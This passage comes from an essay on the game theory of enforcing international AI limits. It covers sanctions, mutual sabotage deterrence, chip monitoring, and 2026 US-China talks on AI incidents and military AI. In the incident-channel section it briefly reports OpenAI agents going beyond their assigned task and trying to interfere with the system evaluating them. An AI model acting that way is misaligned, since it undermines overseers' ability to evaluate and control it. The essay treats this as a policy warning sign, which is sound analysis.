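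The weakest link also matters more for AI. A country that failed to eliminate smallpox in 1970 could try again in 1971, and six years of illegal CFC-11 production only delayed the ozone layer's recovery. If one forbidden AI model could escape human control, there might be no second attempt. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI treaty could not tolerate exceptions as easily as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. With four outsiders as risky as the developers in the earlier example, the total risk would still be 34%, no matter how many members complied.

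Some features of the older treaties would work well for AI limits. A government may be willing to keep a limit but unable to inspect its data centres or stop chip smuggling, just as the countries where smallpox lingered were willing to eradicate it but lacked the means. Such a government would need money and training more than threats, and the United States and China would have good reason to provide both.

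The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also planned to ban trade in products made using CFCs but not containing them, until experts found this impracticable. Inspectors likewise can't tell from a drug or a piece of software which AI model helped design it. This suggests that an AI treaty would work better if it restricted chips and access to computing power rather than the products of forbidden models.

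A technical standard for chips might also spread without much punishment. Barrett and Dannenberg describe how MARPOL, the agreement to limit pollution from ships, set a standard for oil tankers. Coastal states had their own reasons to turn away ships that didn't meet it, and a tanker was worth little to its owner if few ports would let it in. If the largest buyers accepted only chips that can report how they are used, manufacturers might find it cheaper to build all their chips that way. Governments would still need to agree on what the chips should report and how to respond when a report shows a breach.

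## Whether a state that breaks AI limits would be punished

A chip that reports a forbidden training run deters states only if other governments would act on the report. The threat of punishment works only if those governments would detect the breach in time, if they would still want to punish it once it had happened, and if the violating state would lose more than it would gain.

### How large a penalty must be

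Let q be the chance that punishment takes effect before the breach succeeds, L the cheat's loss if it does, and G the cheat's gain if it doesn't. Cheating doesn't pay when

qL > (1 − q)G.

In the earlier formula for an expected penalty, the cheat kept its gain even if others caught it. Here, timely punishment also stops the breach from succeeding. The loss needed to deter a breach is then:

| Gain from a successful breach | q = 50% | q = 80% | q = 95% |
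|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 53 |

Suppose the worst penalty other states can impose is a loss of 20. It deters a breach worth 10 if q, the chance that it arrives in time, is above one third. Deterring a breach worth 1,000 requires q above 98%. That is hard to achieve because several steps must all succeed. If monitors notice 90% of breaches in time, governments agree to act on 80% of those, and their action works quickly enough in 70% of the cases where they act, q is only about 50%.

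A decisive prize also weakens the threat of punishment, because a state that has won military dominance can ignore later penalties. But the prize may be smaller than governments fear. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, the winner of a race would still have to fear its rival's missiles, and G would be large but limited.

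### Resuming the race

The simplest penalty is for the other states to start racing again, which is enough in an assurance game. With the payoffs in the first table, a state that breaks the limit gets 3 instead of 4 even before its rival responds, and 2 once the rival races too. The rival's threat to race is believable because racing against a racer gives it 2, while restraint gives it only 1. The threat mainly reassures each government that it won't have to keep restraining itself alone.

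In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat works only if, as with the grim trigger described earlier, the response is quick and the cheating state cares enough about later years. If the payoff from cheating rises from 4 to 20 and cheating is detected after a year, the threat deters a state only if it values next year's payoff at 94% or more of this year's.

The injured state may also prefer to forgive. Suppose the cheat, once caught, offers to stop. Both states are better off if the injured state accepts, because each then returns to 3 a year, while racing forever would give each only 2. A state that foresees this can cheat for a payoff of 4, then offer to stop and go back to 3. Game theorists call an agreement *renegotiation-proof* if it avoids this problem.

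Two states can solve this problem with a different punishment. After a breach, the offender restrains itself for a year while the injured state races, and then both return to the limit. The injured state gets 4 during that year, so it has no reason to forgive early. The offender gains 1 from the breach and loses 2 the following year. If states value a payoff next year at least half as much as the same payoff this year, the offender gains nothing overall from the breach and would rather accept its punishment than keep racing.

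A country that secretly trained a forbidden AI model might, as punishment, have to shut down its large data centres while its rival caught up. But this punishment requires the offender to cooperate, and a government close to a decisive advantage has little reason to. Letting the rival race for a year could also be dangerous.

Punishment is even harder to carry out in larger groups. In Barrett's ten-country game, the same punishment would have the offender contribute alone while the other nine held back. Each of the nine would get a payoff of 1, compared with 6 if they forgave the offender and everyone cooperated. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that, for this reason, the folk theorem's prediction of full cooperation can fail when there are more than two players.

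Stiff penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them, which helps explain Barrett's result that large groups cooperate fully only when the gains are small. In RAND's model of an AI race, for example, punishing a breach by resuming the race exposes each country to the full expected loss from a catastrophe. So the more dangerous AI is, the more both sides want to forgive a breach, though the danger also makes cheating less attractive. A pact between the United States and China could therefore be easier to enforce than one among ten equal powers, if they could agree on what the offender must give up.

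### What sanctions have achieved

States that don't want to answer a breach with one of their own usually turn to economic sanctions. In the best-known early record of sanctions, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott judged that sanctions had worked in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those 40 cases and accepted only five as successes. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

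Later estimates are closer to the original figure than to Pape's. In the Global Sanctions Data Base, sanctions at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and fully achieved about 35% (New York Times, 2022), though its compilers warned that identifying goals and judging outcomes both involve interpretation. CNAS (2019) estimates that conventional trade and financial sanctions succeed about 40% of the time and most narrowly targeted ones about 20%. Small concessions are easier to win than the end of a weapons programme, so these averages probably overstate how well sanctions would work against a state determined to build superintelligence.

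But most of these counts leave out states that gave way before they were punished. Suppose 100 states consider breaking a rule, 80 drop the idea because they fear sanctions, and sanctions later stop 4 of the 20 that go ahead. The recorded success rate is 20%, although the policy prevented or stopped 84 of the 100 breaches. Records that include threats show more success, and targets that give in at the threat stage tend to concede more. Barrett makes the same point from theory, arguing that a sanction that is believable and large enough never has to be used.

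Nuclear weapons provide the closest test. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) studies countries from 1950 to 2000 using a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions. Miller finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, the threat has deterred countries from starting weapons programmes, though sanctions have seldom stopped programmes already under way. The countries most dependent on the United States for trade and protection had the most to lose, so they held back. Those that started programmes anyway were mainly isolated regimes, on which sanctions had little effect.

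According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards. The decline can't be attributed to sanctions alone, because other things changed over the same period, including the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Miller's stronger evidence is that states dependent on the United States in particular became less likely to start a programme. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014) concludes from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that the threat of sanctions can sometimes also stop an existing programme, when the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

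The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. It had little trade to lose, and its government could make its people bear the hardship. The Council did not stay united either. In 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

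Iran sold oil to much of the world, so it had more to lose, and sanctions helped bring about a 2015 agreement to limit its nuclear programme. In 2018 President Trump left the agreement and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. The following year Iran began to exceed the limits. A review of Miller's later book in the scholarly forum ISSF treats the episode as a sign of how tempting it is for presidents to abandon commitments made by the other party.

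In a separate analysis of sanctions on would-be nuclear powers, CNAS (2019) stresses that a threat deters only if the target believes it can escape punishment by complying. The inequality is easy to extend. If a state expects to suffer the loss L with probability r even when it keeps the limit, deterrence requires

(q − r)L > (1 − q)G.

Suppose a state would lose 20 if sanctioned (L) and gain 10 if it cheated without being caught (G), and the chance that cheating is caught and punished is 50% (q). If the state trusts the promise that it won't be sanctioned for complying, it won't cheat, because the expected loss of 10 exceeds the expected gain of 5. If it sees a 30% chance of sanctions even when it complies, cheating raises that chance by only 20 percentage points. The added expected loss is then 4, which is too small to deter it. American export controls already deny China many advanced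 chips although it has broken no AI limit, so Washington has less left to threaten unless it offers to lift the controls in return for compliance.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is probably the best guide to what would happen if a great power broke an AI limit. Western governments threatened severe sanctions beforehand, and when Russia invaded anyway in February 2022, they froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. But European countries depended on Russian gas and at first left it out of their sanctions, while China and India bought more Russian oil. The sanctions made the war more expensive, yet Russia was still fighting more than three years later. A government that considered superintelligence vital to its survival might accept similar losses, and its trading partners might be just as divided.

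Governments don't try to punish every breach they know about. Kaplow (2015) argues that they look at the offender's record of joining related treaties, which indicates whether punishment is likely to work and how much harm the violation will do. A government might therefore forgive an unlicensed training run by a state with a good record but punish one by a state known for evading rules. Relying on the record saves effort, but it gives a state that plans to cheat a reason to build a good record first.

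Governments that discover a breach may keep it secret. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) finds that publicity can weaken the rules against nuclear weapons, because it reveals how many states break them and makes each violation look more threatening to other states. In an assurance game over AI, news of one hidden data centre could persuade several governments that restraint was no longer safe. Privately demanding that the data centre close might preserve the agreement, but members who didn't know about the breach couldn't add their own penalties.

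For AI, this record suggests that sanctions could be most effective against countries that import their chips, rent their computing power abroad or rely on an ally's protection. These are the most likely third entrants, and other states would have to threaten them with sanctions before they invested heavily. When Russia threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol, Barrett writes, other members hinted at trade restrictions, and that was enough to make even Russia comply. But Russia could gain far less from CFCs than a state might hope to gain from superintelligence.

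### Sabotage as a deterrent

Sanctions take months or years to hurt, and even then the offender can continue its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a more direct response called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by covertly degrading its training runs and escalate, if necessary, to bombing its data centres. The paper compares the result to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack.

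One clear advantage of sabotage over sanctions is that the punisher wants to carry it out. A government that expects a rival's AI to end its independence protects itself by attacking the project, so it is less tempted to forgive the violation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that advanced AI is an easy target for now. Its data centres are huge and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips depends on a few fragile links.

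It is less clear that sabotage hurts the offender enough to deter it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it might as well try. In the inequality, L is only what the state spent on the attempt. If that is 5 and success is worth 100, sabotage must stop the project more than 95% of the time to deter the state.

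Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if a state races anyway. The racer would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down. If it continued despite milder sabotage, it would also reveal its intentions and give its rivals grounds for stronger measures. This is a reasonable case that sabotage would delay a breach, but delay alone doesn't remove the temptation to attempt one.

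The critics' other main worry is that governments would attack the wrong project or miss the right one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that chips and data centres are easier to watch than new algorithms, and that the DeepSeek-R1 model surprised American officials. A country buying chips for an ordinary cloud service could appear to be preparing a bid for dominance. Spying to find out more could also cause alarm, because the same spies could steal a rival's methods.

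A made-up example shows how much the decision to attack depends on the size of the prize. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has a secret project that would succeed. Monitors raise an alarm for 90% of real projects and 10% of harmless ones. An attack always works, but the attacker loses 40 to retaliation. After an alarm, the chance of a real project rises to 32%. Without one, it falls to 0.6%.

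| Loss if the rival wins | Chance needed to justify an attack | No monitoring | Monitors quiet | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 1,000 | 4% | Attack | Wait | Attack |

When the loss is 100, the threat of sabotage is not credible, because the government would not attack even after an alarm. When the loss is 1,000, the government attacks after every alarm, but about two-thirds of its victims are innocent and gain little by complying. Without monitoring, it would attack on suspicion alone, so some monitoring is much better than none.

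Both sides of the debate can find support in these numbers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed escalation steps would reduce the danger. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that open threats of attack would make each government nearly paranoid about the other.

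Mazarr also doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He argues that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but damaging a training run may delay the offender by only a few weeks.

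There is also disagreement about when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja would make fully automated AI research the main warning sign. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If the research took only days or weeks, as one critic they answer suggests, an attack might come too late. They also argue that the line for acting doesn't have to be precise, because vague threats of retaliation seem to have protected the American power grid from cyberattack. But no country could have gained world dominance by attacking the grid, so this is weak evidence that vague threats would deter a bid for superintelligence.

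Wildeford also criticizes the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, doubt that a small lead could bring a decisive advantage. If they are right, rivals would have less reason to attack, and a state tempted to cheat would have less reason to race.

### When sabotage comes without a breach

MAIM assumes that a state can avoid sabotage by holding back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins with a one-shot game between the United States and China in which holding back does not prevent sabotage. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

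For example, suppose each state gets 3 if neither sabotages the other, and sabotage adds 1 to the attacker's payoff and takes 2 from the target's. A lone saboteur then gets 4 and its victim 1, while two saboteurs get 2 each, as in the prisoner's dilemma in the first table. Each state therefore sabotages its rival whether or not the rival keeps to a limit. In the extended inequality, r has risen to equal q, so the threat of sabotage no longer gives either state a reason to comply.

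Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play made restraint easier in RAND's earlier model, but since it doesn't always have that effect, governments can't rely on a long relationship alone to produce cooperation.

Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes growing risks to both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. In the simple case above, the game would become an assurance game if sabotage by either side imposed a loss of more than 1 on both. The two governments might face such a loss if sabotage kept them from working together against terrorists or an escaped AI.

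Mazarr proposes that both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that they disperse and harden their facilities. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, none of which brings decisive power. His plan could remove a cause of war, but it would not enforce an AI limit. It calls for continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and a dispersed, well-defended data centre is harder to sabotage if its owner breaks the limit. For that reason, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid some kinds of hardening. Governments that want a limit may have to choose between keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage and protecting them from a mistaken attack.

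### Leaving the first cheat little to gain

Large penalties are hard to arrange, so it may be easier to reduce what a state can gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie take this approach with their secure processors for AI chips. If the processors reveal a breach almost at once, the other side can start racing before the cheat has built up a lead. The other side would be defending itself by racing, so it wouldn't have to make a special sacrifice to punish the cheat.

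With the values used earlier (1 for keeping the treaty, 1.5 for victory and a 10% risk of catastrophe), a state that cheats but gains no head start wins half the time. Its expected payoff is 0.675, about a third less than it would get by keeping the treaty. At this detection speed, the treaty would survive unless victory was worth more than about 2.2.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would rather lose to other humans than to a machine. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, monitoring must keep the first cheater's chance of winning below 61% instead of 74%. Even a state that cheats without a head start now has an expected payoff of 0.9, so the treaty holds by a much smaller margin.

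A state that is already ahead may find the treaty unattractive from the start. Under the original assumptions, a state with an 80% chance of winning expects a payoff of 1.08 from racing, compared with 1 from the treaty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging state could make up the difference with concessions, but these would have to be much larger if the prize were decisive. If victory were worth 3, the leader would expect 2.16 from racing and would have to receive more than twice the value of an equal treaty.

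In the model, the treaty also ends at the first breach, whereas real breaches would range from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model. Aarne and Petrie propose that after a smaller breach, the offender could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections. As with the year of restraint described earlier, the offender would give up something it values. The injured state would gain information it wants, so it would have less reason to waive the punishment. The injured state might still never regain its confidence, because after finding one secret data centre it would wonder how many others there are.

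Some chips could also require an operating licence that expires unless a government renews it. Members could refuse to renew licences for missing chips, which would reduce the damage without restarting a race. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states might be enough to keep a chip running. The United States and China could then disable a smaller country's chips if every other licensing state agreed, but each could keep licensing its own chips.

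## What governments and developers have said and done

The United States and China are racing to build more capable AI, which is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because joint racing is an equilibrium in both. Two governments that would be glad to stop together will still race if neither expects the other to stop. From outside, their race looks the same as one between governments that would cheat on any limit.

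Suppose an observer initially thinks the two games are equally likely, and that governments in an assurance game would distrust each other enough to race 80% of the time. Seeing a race then raises the chance of a prisoner's dilemma only from 50% to 56%. The observer would learn much more from seeing what a government does once it can check that its rival has held back. Suppose a government would then hold back 80% of the time in an assurance game, but only 10% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma. The chance of a prisoner's dilemma would fall from 50% to 11% if the government held back, and rise from 50% to 82% if it raced.

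Neither government has faced this test, because neither has held back in a way the other could check. What they have said and done can still reveal how they rank some of the payoffs:

| What a government does | Ranking this suggests | Games this would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Races against a rival that is racing | P > S | Harmony, chicken |
| Sincerely asks for a limit on both sides | R > P | Deadlock |
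| Holds back after checking that its rival has, with no penalty to fear | R > T | Prisoner's dilemma, chicken, deadlock |
| Holds back while its rival races | S > P | Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game, deadlock |

Even a sincere call for a joint limit can't show whether a government is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because players in both prefer joint restraint to a race. A government that plans to cheat also has as much reason to praise restraint as one that means it. A government's words or actions are good evidence only if they would harm a cheat more than an honest government.

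### The American case for staying ahead

*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In RAND's terms, this is a claim that A − B, the difference between winning and losing, is large.

President Trump went further on 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", that people were warning about "things that won't happen", and that winning would help address the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The first claim implies a larger A − B, and the second implies a smaller c, the harm from a catastrophe. Both changes move the game in RAND's model closer to a prisoner's dilemma. If A is 100, x is 0.3 and defeat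 is as bad as victory is good, c must exceed 40 for the game to become an assurance game, compared with 16 in the original example.

Trump's third claim resembles Aschenbrenner's argument that a leader has more room to be careful. It fits poorly with his second claim, that the dangers will never arise, because a lead would then not be needed to prevent them.

A president who wanted mutual restraint would have little reason to announce a plan to race, because in an assurance game the announcement would make his rival race too. That makes Trump's words more believable than praise of restraint would be. But he was also speaking to American voters and companies, and a negotiator who is ahead may reject limits in public to get better terms in private.

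Trump rejected a slowdown when a reporter asked only whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Taken literally, his answer suggests deadlock, in which a state would rather have both sides race than have both stop, but it doesn't show what he would do if inspectors could confirm that China had stopped.

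American actions are consistent with Trump's words. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, a practice that earlier controls had generally permitted. Because the restrictions cost American companies some business, they are better evidence of Washington's desire to stay ahead than a speech is. But a government in an assurance game might impose the same restrictions if it distrusted its rival.

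Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. If so, China is giving up better chips now to become less dependent on the United States later. China might want that independence even if it meant to keep an AI limit, but independence would make the limit harder to enforce.

### China's warnings about control

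Xi has spoken about the danger several times. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. At the White House on 24 September, he said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts Xi's openness to boundaries with a social media post in which Trump said he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

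These statements suggest that China's leaders see a real danger of catastrophe and would prefer joint restraint to a race. But China gives up little by making them, and it has other reasons to do so. A cap at the frontier would bind American companies first, and China also wants relief from the export controls it has criticized. Its government would therefore call for shared rules whether it feared a catastrophe or only wanted an advantage.

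In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that warned of losing control of AI. The essay is somewhat better evidence of Beijing's fears than a summit speech, because the journal's main readers are party officials, whom Beijing has less reason to mislead. But it doesn't commit the government to anything or show whether China would comply with a limit or exploit one.

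China also plans new AI legislation. A law that slowed Chinese developers whatever the United States did would be believable evidence of restraint, because China would be giving up progress. Rules on labelling or consumer safety would be much weaker evidence, because developers could follow them and keep racing. A law that let Beijing halt a dangerous training run would also help China keep any promise of restraint. The United States would need a similar power, but Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation and thinks significant safety legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident.

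### The dialogue and the incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China discussed AI in their regular trade talks for the first time. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carries the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement. American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. After Xi's state visit later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

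The US and China described their agreement in different words. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence" instead. This difference is a small coordination problem that translators can manage, but the governments will also need to agree on what they are warning each other about.

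The White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it wasn't clear what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

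The definition matters in cases like a recent incident Wagman describes involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. The published terms do not make clear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing about this incident. The governments could adapt some of Wagman's proposed warning signs, such as increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations or an unusual jump in computing use.

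The channel could reduce one part of c, the risk that an accident leads to war. But a warning helps only if the other side believes it. Suppose an American AI system attacks Chinese hospitals, and China thinks there is a 25% chance that the attack was deliberate. If Washington would report an accident whether or not the attack was deliberate, its report should leave China's estimate at 25%. Now suppose a report must come with the system's logs and help in shutting it down. If an honest government always provides these and a deliberate attacker does so only one time in ten, receiving them should lower China's estimate to about 3%.

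The US-China dialogue is more relevant to AI limits. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If American and Chinese scientists ran the same tests, their governments might agree more closely on how great the danger is. That could prevent a race in which each government is worried but mistakenly believes the other isn't. It could also lead both to conclude that the danger is small, and then neither would want a limit.

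Sharing methods wouldn't reveal what either side is building, so it would do little to create the confidence an assurance game requires. That confidence would depend on reports about particular models or data centres, and access for people who could check them. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Two governments could inspect each other without a global body, but his statement leaves less room for an outside inspectorate.

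### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", energy and farm products. It mentions no AI agreement or inspections. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, though he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

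The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in any military decision involving AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This seems to be the main content of the "joint guardrails" Trump announced. The next meeting of the dialogue was due in November, but neither Bessent's remarks, as AsiaOne reports them, nor the Chinese account mentions a separate working session.

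Like the incident channel, the military pledge mainly reduces the risk of accidental war. Neither government gives up much by keeping it for now, because each already wants its own commanders to decide when to attack. This is close to harmony, so both countries could keep the pledge for years without showing that they would keep a cap on training. Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with the two countries' competition, and argued in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

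Keeping the pledge would become a greater disadvantage if fully automated forces could react faster than human commanders. A country that waited for human approval might then lose to one that didn't, which could turn the pledge into a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating would be hard to detect because a weapon looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its use. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

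Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As a modest test, each government could let the other's experts confirm that one agreed data centre is not running a forbidden type of training. A government that intended to race could still accept if it had other data centres, but it would give up some secrecy. Repeated checks on more facilities would be harder to fake.

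### Developers' calls to slow down

In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed a statement called *Pacing the frontier*. The signatories, who included Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Signing did not oblige anyone to use these tools to slow down.

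When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, and Garekar reports support from leaders at Google too. If they are sincere, they prefer joint restraint to a race, which rules out deadlock between their companies. But their support doesn't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because a company in either would want a binding limit just as much. A company that is ahead may also want everyone to stop while it still leads. Trump and his allies have dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

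Wagman had also thought it fair to ask whether the warnings served the companies' competitive interests. Wagman writes that this suspicion became much harder to sustain after Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, quit Anthropic and warned of a race towards self-improving AI. Someone who only wanted to appear responsible probably wouldn't leave a leading laboratory over it. A resignation is therefore good evidence that one well-informed person is worried, but it can't show how the company would treat an agreement. If the most cautious employees leave, the remaining staff may also be more willing to race.

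### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most half a day for each week of delay. One company can't slow frontier AI development much while its rivals continue.

The six-week delay could still lose Anthropic its lead, and with it some customers and researchers, if its closest rival is only weeks behind. That risk makes the announcement more believable than a signature on a statement, even though the delay does little to reduce the danger. The announcement suggests that Anthropic would rather hold back alone than race, at least for a step of this size. Anthropic might not be willing to wait a year, though, and some of the six weeks may be useful to it anyway, for example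 to improve its security.

Rivals' responses to the delay would help show which game the companies are in, but rivals have had only a few days to decide. In an assurance game, a rival would match the delay if it trusted Anthropic and expected the other leading companies to match it too. A refusal would be ambiguous, because OpenAI might want to pull ahead, doubt that Anthropic had stopped, or fear losing ground to Google or a Chinese developer. Outside evaluators could settle the doubt about Anthropic by confirming that no training run had begun. If OpenAI still refused, and had no reason to fear the others, a prisoner's dilemma would become the more likely explanation.

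### Asking people what they would do

Surveys could supply some of the missing evidence, but the wording of the questions matters. Asking whether AI is developing too fast shows how worried people are, which bears on c. Asking whether the United States and China should agree to slow down compares R with P. To separate the two games, a pollster would need to ask about two situations:

- Inspectors have confirmed that China has stopped. Should the United States stop too, or use the chance to pull ahead?
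- China is still racing. Should the United States stop anyway?

Someone who would stop only in the first situation sees an assurance game. Someone who would race in both situations sees a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, and someone who would stop in both situations sees harmony.

Suppose 60% of people would want America to stop if China also stopped, 20% would want it to stop if China did not, and everyone in the second group is also in the first. Then 40% see an assurance game, 20% see harmony and the remaining 40% want to race either way. If a pollster asked the same people whether America should stop, without mentioning China, support could fall anywhere between 20% and 60%, depending on what they assumed China would do. Such polls could therefore produce very different results even if nobody changed their mind.

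Officials' answers would matter more, but they are harder to get. An American official who publicly promised to stop if China did would also be bargaining, and a Chinese official might not feel free to answer. Anonymous surveys would help. The advisers in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises disagreed about whether to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China, so averaging officials' answers might hide a division inside the government.

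Public pressure could also change a government's payoffs without making people more afraid of catastrophe. Superville and Tang report that Americans in both parties are increasingly worried about the farmland, water and electricity that data centres use. These complaints reduce the ordinary benefits of racing (the interim returns in RAND's repeated model), and voters angry about their electricity bills may want fewer data centres whatever China does.
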